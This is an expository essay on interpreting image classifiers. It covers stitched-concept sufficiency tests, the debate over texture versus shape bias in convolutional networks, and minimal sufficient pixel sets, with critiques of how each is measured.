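A high trigger rate on stitched images means that the network did not need the proper arrangement to predict the target class for those images, but the network may still use arrangement in ordinary photographs. Suppose a second network uses the same patch scores as the simplified BagNet but adds 8 points to "carousel" when a pole is directly below a light. If a stitched image has two lights and two poles but no pole directly below a light, both networks give "carousel" 22 points and "spotlight" 16, so both have a trigger rate of 100% on such images.

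The two networks can give different predictions when the pieces are less decisive. A photograph of a carousel at night might show four patches of lights and only one pole. The pieces then give 29 points to "carousel" and 32 to "spotlight", so the first network wrongly outputs "spotlight". If the pole is below a light, the second network adds its 8 points to "carousel" and classifies the photograph correctly. Scattering the pieces would change the second network's prediction to "spotlight" but leave the first network's unchanged.

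The anagrams resemble the night photograph because their pieces don't determine which animal is present. Shuffled photographs are more like the first stitched image, since many squares still contain fur, feathers or lettering that fits few classes. A network can therefore classify shuffled photographs correctly and still use arrangement when the pieces are ambiguous. The successful stitched classes are probably similar to the shuffled photographs, while the police van may be closer to the anagrams because its wheels and windows fit many vehicles.

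Counting top predictions misses any contribution from arrangement that the target class doesn't need to rank first. An experimenter could detect it by returning the scattered segments to their places and comparing how far the target's logit exceeds the next highest in each version. For the second network, "carousel" is the top prediction both times, but its lead over "spotlight" would be at least 14 points with a pole below a light and 6 with the pieces scattered.

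## Whether the evidence is texture or local shape

When scattered segments are enough for a prediction, the evidence must lie inside the segments, because their arrangement is gone. It could be colour, texture such as stripes, or local shape such as the contour of a wheel. Ghorbani and colleagues linked their stitched images to the claim that convolutional networks are biased towards texture. Other researchers have since challenged that claim, and the stitched images can't show whether a network relied on texture or local shape.

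### The cues in the named classes

The classes that Ghorbani and colleagues name as successes differ in what their segments could show the network.

| Class | Pattern and colour | Local shape | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | Black and white stripes | Very little in a patch of skin | Surface pattern |
| King snake | Coloured bands, scales | Perhaps the edge of the body | Surface pattern |
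| Lionfish | Striped skin | Spines | Mixed |
| Liner | White paint, rows of windows | Bow, funnels, possibly a whole ship | Mixed |
| Basketball | Fabric in team colours | Numbers, collars, shoulders | Clothing that accompanies the ball |

This sorting relies on what such segments usually contain, since nobody has measured which cue the network responds to in them. Spines and skin texture both appear among the most important concepts for the lionfish, which is some direct evidence that its cues are mixed. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 "basketball" training images they looked through. This explains how the network could learn to associate jerseys with basketball, but it doesn't show whether the network recognises a jersey by its colour, number or neckline.

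Pasting a segment transfers its texture, colour and shape together. A cut-out spine keeps its outline, and therefore its shape, even if its surface is painted over. The clustering doesn't separate these cues either. Ghorbani and colleagues chose the layer mixed_8 as a compromise, because earlier layers are better at matching textures and colours and later ones are better at matching objects. Two segments can therefore belong to the same concept because their surfaces look alike or because they show the same part.

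### Pictures with the shape of one class and the texture of another

The claim of texture bias comes mainly from Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, covering 16 categories such as cat, bottle and clock. A style transfer program repainted the objects with the textures, producing, for example, a cat with the skin of an elephant. Each pairing of categories has five pictures, 1,280 in total, and 1,200 of them contain a real conflict. (In the other 80, shape and texture come from the same category.)

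The score is the share of shape answers among all answers that match one of the two cues:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

where $n_s$ counts answers that name the shape's category and $n_t$ those that name the texture's. Ten people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second, scored 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. The experiment didn't include Inception-V3, and GoogLeNet, its predecessor, is the closest match.

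The texture-only pictures are closer to the stitching test than the mixed ones. ResNet-50 classified a picture showing only elephant skin as "Indian elephant" with 81.4% confidence. All four networks classified all 48 texture pictures correctly, but only because the researchers had replaced any picture that at least one network got wrong. The results therefore show that texture can be enough for a prediction, but not how often it is.

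Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout. Man-made objects rarely have a distinctive surface, so for these they used pictures of many copies side by side. Their bottle texture, for example, shows many bottles, each with its own neck and shoulders. By that standard, a blank image covered in jerseys is nearly a texture too. The network's recognition of the stitched images can therefore be consistent with a texture bias in this sense, even if it recognises each jersey by its contours.

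The bias depends on training. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on stylised photographs, made by repainting all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. The network's shape bias was 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on ordinary photographs. They explain the bias in terms of sufficiency: "If textures are sufficient, why should a CNN learn much else?" Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, credit *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) with showing that training objectives and image augmentation matter more than architecture. (Augmentation means altering the training pictures, for instance by blurring them.)

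### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues object to the mixed pictures on three grounds. The transferred texture includes colour and pieces of contour. It also covers the background, so more of the picture supports the texture's category than the shape's. Finally, people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

A control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues gives the second objection some support. When they filled an object's silhouette with texture and left the background white, the networks' texture bias was weaker. However, they consider these pictures much harder to interpret because shape and texture are less clearly separated.

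Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, instead of setting cues against each other, and measured how much accuracy was left. They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet50 had classified with high confidence. They cut each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the squares to disrupt global shape, or into a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names instead of icons.

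The table shows the accuracy under each change as a percentage of the accuracy on the original photographs.

| | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Smoothing filter | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
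| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet50 kept about 80% of its accuracy without fine texture but only 28% after the finer shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. Modern training of the same architecture more than doubled the share of accuracy it kept after the finer shuffle, and CLIP's results were closest to those of people. But EfficientNet, also fairly modern, did worse than the basic ResNet50 on the finer shuffle.

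Each square in the finer shuffle is about 37 pixels wide and covers 2.8% of the picture, while each square in the coarser one covers 11%. ACE's coarsest segments average about 7%, so a stitched image can contain whole parts that the finer shuffle would cut up. The basic ResNet50's low score after the finer shuffle is therefore consistent with the successful stitched images and hints that some of them work because of local shape.

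Small squares also contain plenty of information about the class, since a BagNet with 33-pixel patches classifies 61% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The basic ResNet50 must depend on something else that the shuffle changes. Some of its loss comes from the new borders between squares. As a control, Burgert and colleagues copied only the grid lines of a shuffled picture onto the unshuffled photograph. With an 8-by-8 grid, the basic ResNet50 scored 54.0% with the lines alone and 6.9% with the full shuffle, so the lines could account for about half of its loss. For the modern ResNet50, the figures were 55.4% and 34.4%, so the lines could account for about two thirds. The lines also break some contours, so the control overstates the effect of the borders themselves, but the 28% can't all be due to local shape.

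The changes also differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter leaves 52% of the texture signal, while the 6-by-6 shuffle leaves only 18% of the shape signal, so a network that relied equally on both cues would probably lose more from the shuffle.

Their results for individual classes are more relevant to the stitched images. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy under the filter and 24% under the finer shuffle. It relied more on local shape than on texture for 88% of the classes. The exceptions included zebra, for which it relied unusually little on local shape, as well as corn, guacamole and stone walls. It relied unusually heavily on texture for the sidewinder, a rattlesnake. The zebra and sidewinder results support treating zebra and king snake as classes recognised by surface pattern, although both results come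 from another network and the sidewinder is a different snake from the king snake.

Burgert and colleagues also removed two cues at a time. A ResNet50 kept more accuracy with only shape left than with only texture, and it lost almost all its accuracy with only colour. This comes closer to testing which cue is enough, but the comparison favours shape because the "only shape" pictures were smoothed and turned grey, which leaves about half the texture signal and the whole arrangement of parts.

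The findings apply to networks that classify everyday photographs. In the same tests, networks for medical images relied more on colour, and networks for aerial images relied more on texture.

### Showing one cue by itself

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to name the shape and the texture in each of the mixed pictures. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance), was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. If people can't tell what a texture is supposed to be, their choice of the shape is weak evidence that they prefer shape.

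The score is a ratio, so it does not show how often a network identifies either the shape or the texture. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. A network's shape bias can also rise because the network has become worse at recognising textures.

Measured shape bias also depends on which labels count as answers. When convolutional networks could answer with any ImageNet class, they named the shape in 4% of the mixed pictures and the texture in 21%. When only a preselected set of labels counted, the same networks named the shape in 20% of the same pictures and the texture in 30%. The shape bias calculated from these averages is 16% in the first case and 40% in the second. In the first case, the typical network named neither the shape nor the texture in about three quarters of the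 pictures.

Kim, Lee and colleagues built the REFINED-BIAS dataset to replace the mixed pictures with ones that each show a single cue. It has ten categories with a distinctive shape, such as hourglass and clock, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberry and brain coral. For a shape picture, they blurred the inside of the object and drew its remaining contours in white on black. For a texture picture, they cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

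Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet gave the right class as their top prediction for an average of 46% of the shape pictures and 63% of the texture pictures. Unlike the conflict and suppression experiments, this one tests whether each cue is sufficient by itself, and evidently either can be for some classes.

It is less useful for comparing the cues. The two figures come from different categories, each chosen because its cue is distinctive, so they don't show how well a network would recognise a strawberry from its outline. The texture pictures also apparently keep their colours, unlike the white contours. Contour drawings look less like ordinary photographs than patches of real surface do, and that difference alone may lower the shape figure.

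Kim, Lee and colleagues also propose a score that gives partial credit. It averages $1/r$ over the pictures, where $r$ is the rank of the right label among all labels, so second place counts as 1/2. Dividing the texture average by the sum of the texture and shape averages gives a ResNet-50 a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the mixed pictures. A score of 0.49 indicates almost no preference only if the two sets of categories are equally easy.

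They validate the dataset by checking that networks trained with methods meant to encourage the use of shape get higher shape scores, and they fault the benchmark of Burgert and colleagues for failing this check. This reasoning is partly circular, because an accurate benchmark should fail the check if one of these methods doesn't increase the use of shape.

### Matching the two kinds of damage

In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) start from the unequal strength of the shuffle and the filter. A network can lose accuracy because it relied on the weakened cue, or because the change destroyed a lot of information about the category. To separate these causes, they compare changes that do equal damage according to their Semantic Degradation Index (SDI).

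The index is calculated in four steps, none of which uses the networks under test:

1. The program shrinks each picture to 128 pixels and divides it into 1, 4 and 16 regions, giving 21 regions in all. In each region it measures the strength of patterns at different scales and orientations, using a standard technique called a wavelet decomposition.
2. It condenses these measurements to at most 512 numbers per picture.
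3. It finds up to 15 directions in the space of these numbers that best separate the 16 categories, using only the 800 unaltered pictures.
4. It places the altered pictures in the same space and measures how well the categories are still separated.

Write $z_i$ for the position of picture $i$ in that space, $y_i$ for its category, $\mu_k$ for the average position of category $k$, which has $n_k$ pictures, and $\mu$ for the average of all pictures. The scatter between categories and within them is

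$$S_B = \sum_k n_k \lVert \mu_k - \mu \rVert^2, \qquad S_W = \sum_k \sum_{i:\,y_i = k} \lVert z_i - \mu_k \rVert^2$$

Separability is the ratio $J = S_B / S_W$ (leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero), and the index is the share of it that the change destroys:

$$\mathrm{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

For example, if $S_B$ is 400 and $S_W$ is 100 for the clean pictures, $J$ is 4. If blurring changes these to 300 and 150, $J$ falls to 2 and the SDI is 0.5.

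Jiang and colleagues weakened texture with Gaussian blur and shape with grid distortion, which warps the image. They varied the strength of both and compared networks at similar values of the index. All five convolutional networks, including Inception-V3, lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. They conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

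Matching by SDI is probably not the main reason for the reversal. Before any matching, at one representative setting of each change, four of the five networks kept less accuracy under blur than under distortion. Inception-V3, for example, kept 66.5% under blur and 70.0% under distortion. EfficientNet was the exception, with 75.5% and 72.7%. Much of the difference from the earlier study must therefore come from replacing the shuffle with distortion. Distortion bends a wheel but leaves it in one piece next to the bodywork, whereas a fine shuffle cuts it up and adds borders.

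Blur removes some shape information as well as texture. One of the two shape measures that Jiang and colleagues use to check their changes fell to 57% of its clean value under blur, so some of the accuracy the networks lost may be due to softened contours.

### Is the index a fair yardstick?

The handcrafted features don't come from a network, so they don't build in any network's preference for a cue. But they can still give a wrong estimate of how much information a change destroys.

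Jiang and colleagues criticise simpler measures of shape because moving a picture five pixels sideways lowers them sharply, even though the category is just as clear. But their own features record the strength of a pattern at each location, so moving the picture changes these too. Calculating the SDI of the shifted pictures would show how much this matters. If the index rises a lot, it also overstates the damage from grid distortion, which mostly moves parts of the picture.

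Another problem is that step 3 fits the directions to the same 800 pictures that serve as the clean reference. With 512 numbers per picture, the method can find directions that separate these pictures by chance. Suppose the features were pure noise. If all 512 numbers are used without correction, $J$ would still be about 512/271, or 1.9, on the fitted pictures. (The 271 is 800 pictures minus 16 categories, minus 512, minus 1.) On 800 new pictures it would be about 15/784, or 0.02. The index would then show a loss of 99%, although nobody had altered the pictures.

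The real features carry some information, so the effect must be smaller than this, but part of the damage measured by the index may only be movement away from the fitted positions. Fitting the directions on half the pictures and taking the clean reference from the other half would remove most of this problem.

The index also does not detect a uniform loss of contrast. If blurring halved all distances in the space, $S_B$ and $S_W$ would both fall to a quarter of their original values, and the SDI would be zero. A network trained on sharp photographs might still be much less able to use the fainter signal.

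These problems could make distortion look more damaging to a network than it is, or blur look less damaging. Matching by SDI would then pair strong blur with weak distortion, and a network that relied equally on both cues would appear to rely on texture. It is unknown whether the errors are large enough to produce the whole result. Jiang and colleagues report broadly similar trends with three other measures of separation, but changing the measure wouldn't correct errors that come from the features. They also state that their conclusions depend on the changes, networks, dataset and features they used.

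Human accuracy gives another rough way to compare the smoothing filter with the 3-by-3 shuffle. In the study by Burgert and colleagues, the two affected people about equally: they kept 97.9% of their accuracy under the filter and 96.5% under the shuffle. Yet 11 of the 12 networks lost more accuracy under the filter than under that shuffle, with EfficientNet again the exception. This is consistent with Jiang and colleagues' result but doesn't use their index.

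However, the coarse shuffle leaves most parts whole, so this comparison is between texture and global shape. The dispute over local shape depends on the 6-by-6 shuffle, which lowered people's accuracy by about 24%, and no filter setting in the study lowered it as much. People may also cope with smoothing unusually well because they rely on outlines. A new classifier trained on the altered pictures might be a better yardstick, since its accuracy would show how much learnable information about the category remains.

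### Winning, being needed and being enough

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three properties of a cue as one. Suppose a class needs at least 5 points to outscore all unrelated classes, and its texture and local shape contribute the points in the table.

| Texture | Local shape | Scores higher in a conflict | Needed | Enough alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | Texture | Neither | Both |
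| 6 | 3 | Texture | Texture | Texture |
| 4 | 3 | Texture | Both | Neither |

Texture beats shape in every row, so a conflict experiment can't distinguish these cases. In the last row, the top prediction for the mixed picture would be an unrelated class, but a ratio that counts only shape and texture answers leaves this out. Suppression experiments test the "needed" column. For the first row, their results would indicate that the network relies on neither cue, although either one is enough.

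Stitching tests only the last column, and only with all of a segment's cues together. The high trigger rate for zebra therefore doesn't rule out that the network also recognises zebras by shape. Burgert and colleagues' findings don't contradict the stitching result either, because a network can depend on local shape for most photographs and still predict a few classes from texture alone.

The researchers agree that standard convolutional networks tend to classify the mixed pictures by texture, that training changes how much the networks use each cue, and that altering pictures reduces the networks' accuracy more than it reduces people's. The researchers disagree about whether those networks depend more on texture or on local shape in ordinary photographs.

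That disagreement is partly about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues count a crowd of bottles as a texture, but Burgert and colleagues would count the outline of each bottle as local shape. Wide zebra stripes have strong edges, so they largely survive the filter meant to suppress texture, though a strong blur would merge them into grey.

Editing the segments before stitching them would show which cue produces the prediction. An experimenter could cut each segment into squares slightly wider than one repeat of its pattern and shuffle them, which keeps the texture and colour but breaks up larger contours. A second edit would fill each segment with its average colour, keeping only the outline and colour, and a third would turn the segments grey. If the classes are sorted correctly, the shuffled zebra skin should still produce "zebra", but the network should classify the lionfish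 less accurately once its spines are broken up. The outcome for the jerseys is hard to predict, because the network could be recognising the number, the collar or the team colours.

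## How small a sufficient part can be, and how many there are

A few scattered patches of striped skin are often enough for Inception-V3 to output "zebra", but the head or the legs might be enough too. When several separate parts of a picture are each sufficient, a test of any one of them succeeds, whatever role the others play in the prediction. How informative a successful test is therefore depends on how small sufficient parts can be and how many a picture contains.

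### When any two of four are enough

Suppose a classifier outputs "school bus" whenever a photograph scores at least 5 points, and that yellow paint, black lettering, a row of windows and warning lights add 3 points each. A photograph that shows all four scores 12. Any two of them score 6, so there are six sufficient pairs:

- paint and lettering
- paint and windows
- paint and lights
- lettering and windows
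- lettering and lights
- windows and lights

No concept is sufficient alone, since each scores only 3 points. None is necessary either, because the prediction changes only when three are removed. Removing one leaves 9 points, and removing two leaves 6.

All four concepts add to this classifier's score for the full photograph, so it makes no sense to ask which pair was responsible for the label. An experimenter who stitches paint and lettering together and gets "school bus" might conclude that these two produce the prediction, but the same test with windows and lights would have supported the same conclusion about that pair. Another program might look for paint and lettering first and check the other pairs only if that fails. It would give every picture the same label as this classifier, so pasting or masking concepts could not tell the two programs apart.

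*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) uses a measure that handles such cases better than a yes-or-no test of necessity. A part's degree of responsibility is $1/k$, where $k$ is the size of the smallest set of parts that includes it and whose removal changes the prediction, when removing only some of the set would not. Each of the school bus concepts has a responsibility of 1/3. But responsibility does not measure sufficiency. When the crude fire-engine classifier is given a photograph showing red paint (6 points), a ladder (10) and wheels (4), each part has a responsibility of 1/2, although only the ladder reaches the threshold of 10 on its own.

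Chockler and colleagues prove that the number of minimal sufficient sets can grow exponentially with the number of parts. If any ten of an image's 49 patches were enough, but no fewer, the image would have about 8.2 billion such sets.

### Searching patch by patch

*One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested how common this is by dividing each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs into a 7-by-7 grid and masking all but a few patches. A set of patches counted as sufficient if a VGG network kept at least 90% of its original confidence in the class, and as minimal if no smaller part of the set was also sufficient.

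Testing every combination of patches would take too long, so the study used a beam search. In its widest version, the search starts with the 15 patches that a heatmap ranks highest, adds one patch at a time to each, and keeps only the 15 best combinations after every step. For 80% of the photographs, it found a sufficient set of at most ten patches, which cover about a fifth of the picture.

Structured Attention Graphs are diagrams that start from a few sufficient sets of patches and show how the classifier's confidence falls as patches are removed. In one example, VGG wrongly labels a photograph of a seashore "shopping cart". A coastal fence and its reflection together give more than 83% confidence in that label. The fence alone gives 52%, and the reflection is not enough without the fence.

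It is less clear how many separate sufficient sets a typical photograph has. Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 sets with no patch in common, or 4.51 if two sets may share one patch. But in their breakdown, 79% of photographs have one such non-overlapping set, 15% have two, and 3% have three or four. That implies an average of about 1.2, so the breakdown and the reported average of 1.87 can't both be right. According to the breakdown, 18% of photographs have at least two non-overlapping sets, and about 31% have at least two if the sets may share a patch. The true numbers may be higher, because the search follows up only a few of the possible combinations.

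In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) applied a similar search to 13 networks and 5,000 photographs. They also removed patches from each sufficient set and counted how many of the smaller sets kept at least half the original confidence. The table shows averages per photograph for six of the networks.

| Network | Sufficient sets found | Patches per set | Smaller sets keeping half the confidence |
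|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, trained to imitate a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

These counts are higher than those of Shitole and colleagues, probably because they include sets that share several patches.

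Jiang, Khorram and Li call networks like VGG19 disjunctive. Such a network can recognise an image from any of several small combinations of patches, but its confidence collapses when a combination loses a few of them. They call networks like Swin-T compositional because their confidence declines gradually as patches are removed. The difference depends less on whether a network is a transformer than on how it rescales its activations. Batch normalisation, which is common in convolutional networks, makes a network less compositional. Inception-V3, which the study did not include, also uses batch normalisation.

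The last column exaggerates the contrast between typical photographs. A set of eight patches has 254 smaller non-empty subsets, so nine such sets have fewer than 2,300 in total. Swin-T's average of 7,268 must come largely from a minority of photographs with much larger sets.

### Two rules for what counts as enough

Chockler and colleagues object that a set of patches can satisfy the 90% rule without making the class the top prediction. This can happen only when the network classifies the original photograph with low confidence. If the original confidence is above 56%, 90% of it is more than half the total probability, so no other class can match it. If the original confidence is 30%, the patches need to produce only 27%, and another class could have more.

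The tool MULTEX counts a set as sufficient only if the top prediction stays the same. It found three such sets in a photograph that ResNet50 labels "racket". Two include part of the tennis racket, with about 23% confidence each, and the third shows part of the player's shorts, with 25%. So a part can be sufficient even if it belongs to something that only appears alongside the object.

The rule about the top prediction has the opposite weakness, since a set can pass it even when the classifier has hardly any confidence in the label. ResNet50, for example, labelled a patch of washbasin correctly with 4% confidence. Kelly and Chockler therefore distinguish several types of set. Here $x_S$ is the picture with only the pixels in set $S$ visible, and $x_{-S}$ is the picture with those pixels masked.

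- $S$ is sufficient if $f(x_S) = f(x)$, so the visible pixels alone give the original top prediction.
- $S$ is necessary if $f(x_{-S}) \neq f(x)$, so masking them changes it.
- $S$ is complete if it is both sufficient and necessary.
- $S$ is δ-complete if it is complete and the confidence is at least δ times the original.
- $S$ is 1-complete if it is complete and the confidence equals the original.

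They also require a sufficient, necessary or complete set to be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the same conditions. In the school bus photograph, the sufficient sets are the six pairs. The complete sets are the four groups of three, because any three concepts are enough and removing them leaves only one.

Kelly and Chockler computed these sets for ResNet50, MobileNet (a small convolutional network) and Swin-T, on about 4,000 ImageNet photographs and two other image collections. Sufficient sets covered about 4% of the picture on average, but matching the original confidence exactly took about 53% of it. ResNet50 needed the fewest pixels for both sufficient and complete sets. Swin-T also had small sufficient sets, and MobileNet needed more pixels.

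Showing more of an image doesn't always raise the classifier's confidence. For the washbasin, confidence was 76% with the complete set and 60% with the whole photograph. It didn't fall back to 60% until 82% of the picture was visible.

With a complete set masked, the network often chose a closely related class. It labeled a colobus monkey as a guenon, another monkey, and a ladybug as a leaf beetle. The rest of the image evidently still contained enough information to identify the general kind of animal, though not the exact class.

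### How far "smallest" depends on the search

There are too many possible sets of pixels to check them all, so every reported size for the smallest sufficient set is an upper limit that depends on the search. Kelly and Chockler used ReX, which masks different combinations of regions, ranks pixels by their estimated responsibility for the prediction, and reveals them in that order until the original prediction returns. When they used LIME's ranking instead, the average sufficient set grew from about 4% of the picture to 14%. With Grad-CAM, a heatmap method, the average was about 5% for ResNet50 but 61% for Swin-T.

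*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) used ReX to compare 15 networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Family (three networks each) | Average share of the picture in the sufficient set |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 5.0% to 8.1% |
| EVA (large transformers) | 5.4% to 7.0% |
| ViT | 9.9% to 15.6% |
| ResNet152 | 13.4% to 14.4% |
| Inception | 23.0% to 25.0% |

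Inception-V3 needed 23.9%. A network may need a large set because it uses more of the image or because masked pixels disrupt its predictions, and these figures don't show which.

The sets also differed in location. Between the best networks of each family, the average overlap was 0.14 to 0.30, where 0 means no shared pixels and 1 means identical sets. But ReX can find several sufficient sets in one picture, and this comparison used only the highest-ranked one. The measured overlap could therefore be low even when the same regions are sufficient for both networks, because ReX ranked those regions differently.

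### Pixels that mean nothing to people

Using a different search, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* that an average of 9.1% of the pixels was enough for Inception-V3 to reach at least 90% confidence. Part of the gap from 23.9% may come from the choice of photographs, since they used only ones that the network already classified with at least 90% confidence. Their search also picks scattered pixels by following the network's gradients. It repeatedly masks the pixels whose removal seems to matter least, then restores them in reverse order until the confidence is high enough.

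They call it overinterpretation when a network finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that show nothing recognisable. The chosen pixels lay mostly on the plate and table for a pizza, included bamboo for a giant panda, and lay in the sky for a traffic light. The average size of the set ranged from 1.1% of the picture for "bearskin" (a tall fur hat) to 40.0% for "English foxhound".

Unlike most work on sufficient sets, the study compares the chosen pixels with an equal number of random ones. It keeps 10% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph and 5% in each picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes. The table shows top-1 accuracy.

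| Visible pixels | Inception-V3, ImageNet | ResNet50, ImageNet | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.2% | 76.1% | 95.2% |
| Chosen by the search | 73.9% | 45.1% | 94.8% |
| The same number at random | 0.75% | 0.28% | 10.1% |

On CIFAR-10, random guessing would score 10%, so the random pixels gave ResNet18 essentially no usable information.

Four people also classified 100 CIFAR-10 pictures. They were right 19.2% of the time with 5% of the pixels visible, 40.0% with 30%, and 68.2% with 50%. People therefore get very little information from the pixels that suffice for the network, and so do other networks. A second ResNet18, trained separately on the same full pictures, correctly classified only 25.8% of the 5% sets chosen for the first one, so the sets are specific to one network as well as to one picture.

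Carter, Jain and colleagues argue that the chosen pixels nevertheless contain real patterns, because new networks trained only on such pixels do well on test images reduced in the same way. A new Inception-V3 reached 71.4% accuracy on ImageNet. However, the search selects pixels that support the first network's prediction, so their positions may reveal the predicted class. If a procedure kept the top row of pixels for cats and the bottom row for dogs, a new network could separate them perfectly even if every kept pixel had the same colour. A new Inception-V3 trained on randomly chosen pixels also reached 64.5%, so most of the 71.4% doesn't depend on the selection.

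The chosen ImageNet pixels tended to lie near the borders of the pictures, so Carter, Jain and colleagues conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. But several different sets of pixels can each be sufficient for the same prediction. On CIFAR-10, the gradient search also favoured the edges, while their original search found different sets that were just as sufficient. The gradient search also often discarded the pixels with the highest heatmap values first. The network may therefore depend mostly on the object when the object is visible, even though the border pixels are sufficient.

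### A control of the same size

Finding some sufficient part of a picture can therefore be easy. Suppose a random set of pixels worked 0.75% of the time, as it did for Inception-V3, and that every attempt were independent. Trying 100 random sets would then find a sufficient one with a probability of

$$1 - (1 - 0.0075)^{100} \approx 0.53$$

Real attempts on the same picture aren't independent, so the figure is only illustrative. But a gradient-guided search is far more efficient than random attempts, and it succeeds for nearly every picture the network classifies confidently.

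A test of concepts should therefore compare the top-ranked segments with equally large sets of unimportant ones. For every stitched image, an experimenter could make a second version, replacing each top-ranked segment with a low-ranked one of almost the same area, from the same photograph and in the same position. The difference between the two trigger rates would reflect the segments' content rather than their size. Ghorbani and colleagues report no such matching, either for the low-ranked concepts in their draft or for the addition test on photographs.

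An experimenter who tries many groups of important segments and reports the best one must make as many attempts with unimportant segments for the control. Otherwise the extra attempts alone could produce a difference.

Without a control, any ranking of the four school bus concepts would pass a sufficiency test, whether it put paint and lettering first or last.

### One pattern in many pictures

There is a good argument that sufficiency means more for concepts than for pixel sets. Carter, Jain and colleagues themselves contrast their pixel sets, which come from single images and mean nothing to people, with the concepts that Ghorbani and colleagues find using ACE. The pixel search can choose among the 89,401 pixels of an Inception-V3 input, guided by the network's response to that same image. ACE chooses four concepts from at most 25, which allows at most 12,650 combinations, and the same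 four must then work in 100 stitched images with different segments in random positions.

Suppose a group of unimportant concepts triggers the class in 1% of images. Even among 12,650 such groups, the probability that any would trigger it in at least 80 of 100 independent images is practically zero. The stitched images aren't fully independent, but luck doesn't plausibly explain a rate of 80%. Many groups of concepts may still have high rates, so the matched control is also needed.

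The strength of this evidence comes from repetition, so a pattern that nobody could name would be equally good evidence of sufficiency if it worked in 100 pictures. With a recognisable concept, however, people can collect new examples without the network's help and try them on other networks.

One way to combine the two approaches is to start with sufficient sets for single photographs and look for parts that recur. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) does this by dividing each photograph into segments with SLIC, finding as many minimal sufficient sets of segments as it can, and building part-based explanations from them. If wheels recurred in the sufficient sets of different vehicle photographs, that would be better evidence for the concept than one photograph in which a wheel was enough.

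Even when a segment is sufficient, its name may not describe what the network responds to. A jersey segment could be enough because of a few scattered pixels inside it. An experimenter could check this by running the pixel search within the stitched segments. "Jersey" would be a fair description of the evidence if the sufficient pixels usually fell on numbers and collars, but not if they formed no recognisable pattern.

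Work on medical images suggests that very simple properties of one image's sufficient set can change the label of another image. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, studied networks that detect tumours in brain scans and malignant skin lesions. They took a sufficient set from an image that the network labelled as diseased and kept only a sorted list of its pixel values, which discards all shape and texture. They then shifted a small area of a similar image, labelled as healthy, towards those values until the label changed. In the successful cases, colour or brightness in the right place was enough to change the label, although a person might have described the original sufficient set as a tumour.

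## What the blank background and the pasted edges do to the result

A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so an experimenter who removes part of a photograph has to replace it with something, and the network responds to the replacement too. When Inception-V3 fails to recognise scattered pieces of a police van on a blank background, the reason could be the van's missing structure or the blank background.

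### How a stitched image differs from a photograph

Most of a stitched image is one flat colour. Few ImageNet photographs look like that, so training did little to determine the network's output for such an image.

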